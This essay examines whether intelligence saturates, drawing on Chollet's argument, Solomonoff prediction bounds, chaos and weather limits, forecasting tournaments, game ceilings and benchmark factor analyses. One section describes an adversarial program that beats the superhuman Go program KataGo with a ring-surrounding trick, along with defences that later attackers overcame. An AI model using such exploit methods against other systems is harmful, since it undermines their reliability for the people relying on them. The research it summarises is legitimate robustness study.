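A biologist who keeps collecting beetles may never run out of new ones, but at some point she will probably stop getting better at telling them apart. The main argument for saturation is that skill levels off in a similar way in most domains, because the data contain limited information and outcomes depend partly on chance. If people are already near the limit in the domains that matter to them, a more intelligent machine would add little in those domains.

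### Making the ball rounder

Chollet posted a short version of this argument on social media in March 2026, and Towell quotes the central passage. Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", though people think of it as unbounded, like height. In his comparison, increasing intelligence is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower, and a ball that is already quite round can't get much rounder. He thought that smart individuals were still slightly short of the optimum. He granted that machines would also be faster and have better memories, but expected people to get most of those benefits from tools.

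The ratio is the skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, roughly as in Chollet's 2019 paper. If raising it is like rounding a ball, the room left to improve depends on the starting shape. A sphere has the smallest surface area of any shape with the same volume, about 81% of a cube's and about 94% of a twenty-sided die's, so there is a fair amount of rounding left to do on a cube but very little on the die. We can't tell from the metaphor which of the two a human mind resembles.

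Towell agrees that people are close to the optimum at learning from few examples, though he thinks they are far from it at problems with hundreds of interacting parts. For the first claim he cites ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed, on which he says people score about 85% and AI systems much less. That comparison is out of date, since the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original version of the test. Neither score is strong evidence about the optimum, because the models have practised on far more data than any person sees.

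*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that AI systems probably have not become much more sample-efficient in the last few years, and that most of their progress has come from more and better data. If so, a system can become far more useful while the skill it gains from a given amount of data hardly changes. A limit on this conversion ratio therefore does not limit skill, provided that someone can supply more data.

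Towell also argues that hunches are evidence of our shortcomings, because a hunch is a pattern that part of the brain has detected but conscious thought can't put into words. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, retells an example from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire, with little effect. Something felt wrong, so he ordered everyone out, and then the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. He later worked out that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, but at the time he attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception. It isn't clear that this counts against Chollet, because the lieutenant's brain had extracted what it needed from very little data, even though he couldn't have explained it to his crew.

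### The best possible predictor

Prediction has a provable optimum. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor, which later became AIXI's predictor. It gives a probability for the next binary digit in a string by taking a weighted average of the forecasts of every source that a computer could simulate. As in the universal intelligence score, a source that takes K bits to describe starts with a weight of about 2^(−K). Sources that predict well gain weight as data arrives.

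We can compare it with an informed predictor, which knows the true source and so always gives the right probability. Fourteen years later Solomonoff proved a limit on the difference between the two. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states it as

expected total of (gap)² < ½ × ln 2 × K ≈ 0.35 K

The gap is the difference between the two predictors' probabilities that the next digit is 1. The total covers every digit of an endless string, and for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that total is at most about 347. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a figure twice as large because it also counts the same gap for the probability that the next digit is 0. Both bounds hold up to a constant that depends on the reference machine.

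The true source has a weight of 2^(−1000) in the mixture, so the mixture gives any string at least 2^(−1000) times the probability that the true source gives it. We can score this with the penalty points we used for Laplace's rule, where a probability of 1/2 adds one point and 1/4 adds two. The ideal predictor can never be more than 1,000 points behind the informed one, even after a trillion digits. A gap of d between their predictions adds at least 2.9 × d² points to that difference on average, so the squared gaps can't add up to more than about 347.

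Hutter converts this into a limit on wrong guesses, for predictors that guess 1 as often as their own probability says they should. If the informed predictor makes E errors, the ideal one makes at most

H + √(2EH)

more on average, where H is about 0.69 K. With a 1,000-bit source that involves no chance, E is zero and the ideal predictor makes at most about 693 mistakes, ever. If chance causes the informed predictor to make a million errors, the ideal one makes at most about 38,000 more, or 4%. At a billion errors the excess is down to 0.12%. In the long run, nearly all the mistakes are ones that even full knowledge of the source wouldn't have prevented.

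The proof of saturation is sound, but it concerns a predictor that no computer can run, and it doesn't show how close people are to that predictor. It also allows saturation to take a very long time if the domain is complicated. For a source of a billion bits, about the size of a large software project, the limit would allow a gap of 0.1 to persist for 35 billion digits, or about 1,100 years at one digit a second.

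The guarantee is weaker when only part of the data follows a pattern. In the string 00 11 00 00 11, for example, every second digit repeats the one before it, while the other digits could come from a source that no computer can simulate. An earlier result showed that the ideal predictor's errors on the repeated digits shrink to zero. But Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proved that for some patterns of this general kind, the total error on the predictable digits is infinite. The total squared error is finite, but their upper bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern, whereas Solomonoff's grows only in proportion to that length. Real domains often mix regularities with things nobody can predict, so a learner may do worse in them than the simple version of the theorem suggests.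 That would leave more room for other learners to do better.

### Errors that nobody can avoid

Solomonoff's limit covers only the errors that come from not knowing the source. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor makes. In Legg and Hutter's coin game, nobody can do better than always guessing the more likely result. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, that strategy is right 70% of the time.

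Forecasters usually give probabilities, and one common way to grade them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Lower is better. Someone who gives heads a probability of p will score, on average,

0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 100% scores 0.30. The best forecast, 70%, scores 0.21, so knowing everything about the coin improves the score by only 0.04 over knowing nothing about it.

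The 0.21 is irreducible only for someone who has no other information. The statistician Persi Diaconis had technicians build a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it lands the same way every time. If we could measure a toss that precisely just as the coin left the hand, we could predict the result. What counts as irreducible therefore always depends on the available data, and someone who reaches the limit may still be able to collect more.

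Chaos limits how much this helps. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos sets a low limit on some abilities, however intelligent the predictor is. One of their examples is pinball. When a ball hits a round bumper slightly to one side of where we expected, it leaves at a noticeably different angle, so it hits the next bumper even further from where we expected.

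Suppose each bounce of a pinball multiplies the error in its predicted position by ten. If we know where the ball is to within a tenth of a millimetre, we will be wrong by a centimetre after two bounces, which is enough to miss a bumper. Measuring a thousand times more precisely gives us three more bounces. Measuring to the width of an atom, another factor of a thousand, gives us three more, or eight in all. Quantum mechanics stops us from going much further, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict where the ball will be after 20 bounces.

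Heninger and Johnson admit that some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. For example, we might know how often a pinball will hit each bumper over a thousand games, and a better mind might know it more exactly. In harder cases, these statistics also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate. But they say nobody has settled how much chaos in single neurons affects the brain as a whole.

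Several readers replied that intelligence isn't mainly about prediction. A good pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it instead of working out the next 20 bounces, and each time she catches it on a flipper, the error starts again from almost nothing. People deal with weather they can't forecast by building roofs. One reader went further and said chaotic systems can be steered, because a tiny push in the right place can have a large effect later. NASA engineers did something like this in the 1980s, when they used small engine burns and passes by the moon to send an old spacecraft to a comet. Others answered that steering requires some prediction, so the pushes have to continue, and that other agents in the system will resist.

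Another reader objected that the essay conflates superhuman ability with omniscience. An AI equivalent to ten trillion clever people, each thinking a hundred times as fast as normal, would be far more capable than we are without being omniscient. Sotala argues more generally that real limits on prediction don't imply that people are close to them. We have to look at particular domains to find out whether they are.

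### Ten days of weather, or thirty

The weather is chaotic, and we know a lot about how much forecasters have improved. Lewis Fry Richardson published the first serious attempt to calculate the weather in 1922. He spent about six weeks on a six-hour forecast, which gave a pressure change of 145 hectopascals, more than most hurricanes bring, at a place where the barometer had hardly moved. Unaided people were clearly far from the limit of forecasting skill.

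Computers and satellites have extended useful weather forecasts by about a day per decade. Heninger and Johnson put the current limit at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than quoting the usual weather for the time of year. Since Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, most meteorologists have thought that no method can make day-to-day forecasts useful beyond about two weeks. If they are right, forecasts can gain only about four more days. As in pinball, much more precise measurements extend the prediction only modestly. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the errors in the starting measurements to a tenth would extend forecasts by up to five days.

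In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim questioned the two-week limit, using GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past data. They adjusted the starting conditions of its 2020 forecasts until the forecasts matched the actual weather as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts still had some skill after 30 days. If 30 days were the real limit, today's forecasts would reach only a third of the way to it.

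But nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because Vonich and Hakim chose the starting conditions using the later weather. The same starting conditions reduced a different trained model's errors by no more than 21%, so some of the improvement probably came from correcting GraphCast's faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found in 2023 that tiny errors grow more slowly in a model of this type than in the real atmosphere, which could make the weather look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit may well be correct, but even though it was among the best-established limits on any human skill, we don't know how long it is to within a factor of two.

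### Elections and other human affairs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton AI researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea of irreducible error much more widely. They argue that chess is unusual because human limitations matter enough there for machines to far outperform people. In many other tasks, they think most of the error comes from chance and people are already close to the best achievable performance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

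We can test this prediction with ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs to score people and AI models on their forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best AI model. The models had already overtaken ordinary members of the public. The institute projected that if the trend continued, they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

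In 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, forecasting tournaments in which people and machines answer the same questions. This is evidence that machines can keep up with good human forecasters, but it is only one tournament, and luck matters a lot. If 50 unrelated questions each have a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 60% every time will still outscore a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, about 22% of the time. The winner of a tournament with hundreds of entrants has probably been lucky as well as skilled.

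Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not beat trained teams by a meaningful margin, so matching superforecasters or winning a forecasting cup doesn't refute them. The evidence so far fits both their view that people are near the ceiling and the view that machines are passing the human level on the way to much better forecasting. Results over the next few years should distinguish the two. If AI scores level off just below 0.08, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right.

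We can't find the ceiling from the scores alone. By the formula for the coin, a forecaster's average Brier score is the irreducible error plus the average squared distance between their forecasts and the true probabilities. If the superforecasters' 0.081 was all irreducible error, their probabilities were perfect, and those of the best AI were typically off by about 14 percentage points. If none of it was irreducible, the superforecasters were typically off by about 28 points. The irreducible share is presumably somewhere in between, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

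Before AI, most people's forecasts were less accurate than they could have been. In the tournaments that Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran for American intelligence agencies from 2011, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. An expert who saw how badly pundits did in 2010 might have blamed chance for errors that careful amateurs soon avoided.

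Poor performance can also come from a lack of feedback. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters, livestock judges and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers, court judges and intelligence analysts perform badly. Shanteau attributed the difference largely to feedback. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon finds out whether she was right, whereas a parole officer may never learn what would have happened to the prisoners he kept inside. If Shanteau is right, some of the error that looks like chance comes from a lack of practice with clear results. Machines have the same difficulty. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) points out that AI has made most progress in fields such as coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, where data are plentiful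 and answers are quickly right or wrong.

### How far people were from perfect play

Games have no missing data in this sense, and in checkers we know the limit of skill exactly. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved the game, after running computers on and off for 18 years. They showed that it ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

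The best human checkers player was already very close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in more than 40 years of serious play. In 1992 he played 39 games against the Alberta team's program Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing 33. They drew all six games of a second match in 1994 before Tinsley, who was ill, withdrew. A perfect player might have beaten him now and then, but he had very little room to improve. Chollet's picture of an almost round ball is therefore accurate for at least one checkers player.

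Nobody has solved chess, but we can estimate the ceiling on skill from games in which very strong players have plenty of time. In correspondence chess, players take days over each move and may consult computers, and well over nine in ten games in recent world championship finals have been draws. Organisers of computer tournaments now make the programs start from lopsided openings because otherwise nearly every game would be drawn. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that perfect play leads to a draw and that today's best play is hard to beat.

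People were much further from the ceiling in chess than in checkers. Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated around 3600 on the lists that rank computers. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but taken at face value, a 700-point gap means Carlsen would score about two points in a hundred games against such a program. Before strong programs existed, nobody could have known this from watching grandmasters play each other, since grandmasters also drew about half their games.

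Go leaves even more room for improvement, and its ceiling is unknown. DeepMind's AlphaGo could still improve a great deal when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The next year a later version, AlphaGo Zero, won all hundred games it played against the version that had beaten Lee. In 2019 Lee played three games against HanDol, a Korean program. He lost the even game and split the two games in which he had a head start of two stones. The gap between them was therefore about two stones, which among amateurs would be a difference of about two ranks. Top programs have improved since, although they have weaknesses that even amateurs can exploit.

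Professional Go also shows that a plateau can reasonably be mistaken for the limit of human skill, or even of any player's skill. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves hardly changed for more than 60 years. After AlphaGo, professionals played noticeably better and made more moves that nobody had tried before. They had been playing well below the best they could do, and needed to see better play to improve.

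People had come closer to the limit in some of these games than in others, and experts couldn't tell how close they were from their own experience of the game. This counts against confident claims that people are near the limit in politics or medicine. It counts equally against the claim that they can't be, since Tinsley was near the limit in checkers. Games may also suggest more room for improvement than is usual, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say, because neither player has to deal with chance or missing data.

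### Getting better data

The theorems about ideal prediction assume that the predictor doesn't choose its data. People and machines can also choose what to measure, and a better reasoner will usually choose better. Suppose one of 27 coins is slightly heavier than the others, and we have a balance. Comparing the coins in pairs can take up to 13 weighings. If we instead weigh nine against nine, the heavy coin is in the pan that sinks, or among the nine left out if the pans balance. Dividing the remaining coins into thirds in the same way finds it in two more weighings, for a total of three. This skill has a limit too. Two weighings have only nine possible outcomes, so no plan can guarantee finding the heavy coin among 27 in fewer than three.

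The Korea Times compares the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, who was also trying to build an aeroplane in 1903. Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs, but his machine fell into the Potomac. The article concludes that constant correction from reality matters more than brilliance, though someone has to think of the corrections. The Wrights suspected that the published figures for lift were wrong, so they built a small wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes in it. Langley could have run similar experiments, so the brothers' advantage was partly in knowing what to measure. This seems a fair example of intelligence raising a limit that data had set.

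### Patterns too diffuse for people

Data that people already have may also contain patterns that no one can see. The economist Noah Smith suggests there may be many regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but that machines can still use. He calls them "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple principles to explain how people communicate, with limited success, and then language models learned to communicate without any such principles. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air might be similar. If they are, human performance in these domains is a poor guide to the irreducible error.

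Medicine offers a better example of an undiscovered pattern than language does, because people constantly use the regularities of language even if they can't state them. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye. Shown one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had looked at such photographs for over a century without knowing that they revealed a patient's sex. Anyone asked how well a doctor could do at this task would have said about 50%, and it would have been natural to attribute the errors to chance.

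Other data seem to contain few or no such hidden patterns. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about each of several thousand American children, collected from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict how the children and their families would be doing when the children were fifteen. The best predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and about a twentieth of the variation in whether families were evicted. Many teams used elaborate machine learning methods, but a simple formula with four inputs did almost as well as the best of them. This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Another method might still do better, particularly with data on millions of children instead of thousands, but any such pattern in these data would have to be very hard to find.

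We therefore can't say in general whether apparent noise is really noise. We have to try better methods on each kind of data, and so far they have found patterns in some cases but not in others. Smith himself thinks Chollet may be right that individual people are close to the limit at drawing conclusions from a few facts, and that machines will matter mostly because they can handle enormous amounts of data and run in many copies. This would be a large change even if machines never got better than people at drawing conclusions from a few facts.

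### Many ceilings and no last domain

Suppose Chollet is right and every domain has an optimum that people have nearly reached. Someone who is already at 90% of the best achievable can improve by at most a ninth in each domain she knows. In a domain that nobody has entered yet, all of the possible improvement remains. When Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw tiny creatures in lake water through one of his lenses in 1674, nobody had any skill at treating bacterial infections by killing the bacteria, or knew that such a skill could exist. It took two more centuries of work before doctors could make much use of what he saw.

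## Whether AI systems improve evenly across domains

Researchers can use AI systems to test two premises of the argument, that difficulty is uneven across domains and that greater generality opens new domains. They test hundreds of AI models on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with agreed scoring. If one general ability raises a model's scores on all of them, greater generality does open new domains. But if developers have to work on each domain separately, a model may do well in many domains only because its developers did a lot of work.

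### One ability behind many tests

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He suggested that a single general ability, which he called g, was responsible. His method grew into factor analysis, which separates the variation that several tests share from the variation peculiar to each. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies factor analysis to AI by treating models as the test-takers. It borrows only the mathematics and does not claim that models think like people.

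Models' scores agree with each other to a surprising extent. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. Benchmarks from different categories had a median correlation of 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the largest shared component accounts for

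(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the total variation. With 12 tests and a correlation of 0.79, that is 81%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, examined 12 benchmarks with that average correlation and found 79%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The usual figure for people is 40–60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

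Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Adults read and run better than toddlers, but that doesn't show that reading and running depend on the same ability. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering several years will correlate for the same reason. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. After a similar correction by Zhu, the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for that drop is −5 to 33 percentage points, so we don't know how much of the agreement is due to age. A large shared component remains after either correction.

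Researchers disagree about how many smaller abilities lie beneath a model's general ability, partly because they use different rules for counting them. Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, Maimon and colleagues found eight, and Zhu found only one under a rule chosen in advance. Zhu also hid models' scores on each of four benchmarks that imitate paid work, one benchmark at a time, and predicted them from scores on the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and three separate factors accounted for 81%. With prediction methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the three factors. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, and the remaining differences are small and hard to identify.

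Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among the four after that. He concedes that four models are too few to confirm the trend. If four models had random scores on four tests, the largest component would account for roughly 60% of the variation on average, so the 64% figure provides almost no evidence.

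### How one number can stand for 41 benchmarks

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. According to its *Overview*, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks. Scores from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark.

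Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that make the actual scores likely, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

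The index has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, and Epoch AI's figures show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index can keep rising at this rate even as scores on a single benchmark level off. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, a 14-point gain roughly triples the ratio of success to failure, so a best score of 50% would rise to 75% after one year, 90% after two and 97% after three. The yearly gain on the benchmark would shrink from 25 percentage points to 7 while the index kept rising by 14 points a year. As with Hutter's rescaled chess scores, the lack of a maximum on the scale doesn't show that achievement is unlimited.

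The index also leaves out much of the variation in benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component accounts for only about half of it, less than in the other studies, perhaps because Epoch AI used a wider range of benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores. Only one other component stood out from noise, and only barely. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at long tasks involving tools and bad at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

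Epoch AI uses this result to ask why the general component exists. Models may have a single deep ability, so that developers who improve it improve everything. Or they may have many unrelated abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at maths as a result.

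A single scale works even less well when it includes people. In 2024 GPT-4o solved about 5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, most of which ordinary people can do, but answered about half the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Skilled people from other fields got about a third of the GPQA questions right, even with web access. Wherever the scale places those people relative to GPT-4o, it will be wrong about one of the two tests.

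### Whether abler minds are less general

In 1927 Spearman reported that the average correlation between mental tests was 0.47 among ordinary children and 0.78 among children whom doctors of the time classed as mentally defective. He concluded that general ability has diminishing returns, meaning that the more a person has, the less a further increase improves their performance on any particular test. If the same law applies above the human level, further gains in general ability will eventually add little, and very capable minds will improve mainly by specialising.

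Test design may explain some of this pattern. If the best pupils all score between 18 and 20 out of 20 in arithmetic, careless slips will cause most of the differences between their scores, and those scores will hardly correlate with anything.

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues got around this problem in 2021 by measuring each individual's generality separately, without correlations. They plotted the individual's success rate against the difficulty of the tasks and defined capability, Ψ, as the area under the curve. They then calculated a second quantity, M, by multiplying the success rate at each difficulty by that difficulty and adding up the results. The individual's spread is

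√(2M − Ψ²)

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A student who solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder has Ψ = 5 and M = 12.5, so her spread is zero and her generality is infinite. A student who solves half the problems at every level also has a capability of 5, but his M is 25, his spread is 5 and his generality is 0.2.

The researchers found almost no sign of diminishing returns. Among 496 people solving mazes, the correlation between capability and generality (rescaled to run from −1 to 1) was 0.03. Among 48 people completing letter series such as a, c, e, g, it was 0.36, so more capable people tended to be somewhat more general. The main exception was a set of programs that classify flowers, where the result depended on how the researchers measured difficulty. Two programs that looked only for evenly spaced letters solved some very hard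 series but were less general than most of the people because they missed easy series of other kinds.

These results weaken one reason for expecting generality to saturate. But each test covers only one kind of problem, and a system could solve any maze and still fail at everything else. The study also predates the language models that now make the question pressing.

### Strange intelligence

In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two months later, Alek Safar published ClockBench, which asks models to read pictures of analog clocks. The best model got 13% right, while people got 89%. This is an extreme case of jaggedness, where a system is very strong at some tasks but weak at others that look similar or easier. By spring 2026, Stanford's *AI Index* reported that the best model scored about 50%,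 so the gap was still large but closing quickly.

*A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten broad abilities drawn from research on human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 points in total, and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57. Progress over those two years was broad but very uneven. The maths score rose from 4 to 10, while the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at 0.

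The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think we should expect AI systems to have uneven abilities. They call human intelligence "familiar" and machine intelligence "strange", since machines have different architectures and never faced the pressures that shaped animals. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they think reducing it to a single number requires arbitrary choices, because there is no correct list of goals and environments or correct way to weight them.

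GPT-5's score of 57 points can change a lot with the weights. The model gets 63% of the available points if we drop long-term memory storage from the list, but only 32% if we give memory storage half the total weight and divide the rest equally. Both choices are defensible, since people with severe amnesia can be very intelligent but can't hold most jobs.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against concluding too much from bizarre mistakes. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier will label it as something completely different. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the classifiers were responding consistently to real patterns that people can't see, although critics have taken such mistakes as proof that these programs understand nothing. People also make ridiculous mistakes when they see optical illusions, and we don't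 conclude that they lack general intelligence.

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the third premise of the argument from uneven domains needs rewording, because it refers to "a more general system" as if generality could be measured on a scale. We can instead call one system more general than another if it can do everything the other can and something else besides, which doesn't require assigning weights to different abilities. Many pairs of minds can't be ranked this way, including people and today's AI models, but the correlations between benchmarks suggest that new models usually come close to meeting this definition when compared with much older ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. That seems much less certain, since every particular gap could close while the architectures still differ.

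### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Gaps can also appear inside a domain that a machine seems to have mastered. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it loses to human amateurs.

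The attacking program's best strategy is to let KataGo, a Go program, surround some of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, although a decent amateur would see it coming. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

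Two years later Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was to train KataGo on positions of this kind, which its developers had already begun doing. The second was to alternate between training new attackers and training the program to resist them. The third was to use a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs 91%, 81% and 78% of the time. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

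KataGo's weakness is good evidence that ability can be uneven within a single domain. A program can play far above the human level on average and still play some easy positions terribly. Ordinary opponents had hardly ever reached those positions, so neither ratings nor win rates against people revealed the weakness. People probably have weaknesses too, which stay hidden because nobody can play millions of practice games against a copy of a particular grandmaster. Fixing the weakness would improve KataGo, but it would matter mostly when somebody is trying to exploit it.

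### Why there is always another benchmark

When AI systems master a benchmark, researchers build a harder one. Chollet's ARC-AGI series is a clear example. ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, consists of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver must explore small games without instructions and work out the goal. People can solve all of these games. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so a system that finishes a game by trial and error scores very low.

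FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. It began with 50 problems and now has 43, after a June 2026 revision that corrected many errors, so early and late scores aren't strictly comparable. The table's figures for the ARC Prize Foundation's tests come from the foundation itself, except for the 2020 contest result. The FrontierMath figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

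| Benchmark | Launched | Best AI score near launch | Later high score | Time between launch and later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20%, in a 2020 contest | 97.5%, July 2026 | over six years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 5% | 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 (Standard harness) | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7%, September 2026 | under six months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |

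*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for the same model on the same day, each with a different harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing which information stays available to the model. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore nearly saturated only with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference shows that a model's apparent limits may depend on the tools around it.

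This succession of benchmarks does not show that domains never run out, because researchers build new tests from tasks that current systems fail. Suppose there are only 1,000 kinds of puzzle and a system can solve 900 of them. A researcher who wants a hard benchmark will choose 50 of the other 100, and once the system has mastered those, the next researcher will choose the last 50. Scores on both benchmarks will start near zero and rise until the tests are saturated, exactly as they would if the supply of puzzles were endless. Epoch AI suspects a further selection effect, in which benchmarks attract attention if the best models do badly on them. Researchers may also never publish a test that every model already passes.

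Nearly all these tests also cover things people can already do. Ordinary people can solve the ARC puzzles, and the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems know the answers. When AI systems master such tests, they are catching up with us. The results don't show how many domains lie beyond human reach, the question that matters most for an argument about unlimited intelligence.

Researchers could avoid most of the selection effect by drawing tasks at random from a fixed source, such as work that companies pay freelancers to do, before seeing which tasks the models fail. They could also record how much effort it takes to find a new task that people can do and the best models can't. If that effort keeps rising and careful searches eventually find nothing, AI is running out of domains where it falls short of people, but if such tasks stay easy to find, it probably isn't.

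### Whether skill carries over

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems would not quickly become superhuman in every domain, even if they took over AI research and each generation designed a better one. Reed expects AI systems doing research in isolation to keep raising benchmark scores without getting much better at anything outside the laboratory. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

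Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programmers have put a huge amount of code on the internet, so models can practise coding by predicting it. For most other work, people have published only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on such material to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. He says Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

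Reed then considers two ways around the shortage. Learning more from each example doesn't help, he says, if there are no relevant examples. Simulations don't help either, because the AI researchers couldn't tell whether a simulation was accurate in a domain they hadn't mastered. In markets and politics, the necessary data don't exist until people respond to what the system does. Even in coding, automatic checks can mislead. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that pass them on one popular benchmark. He therefore expects AI to master most domains only as companies put it to work in them, one after another. He admits that parts of the argument are guesses.

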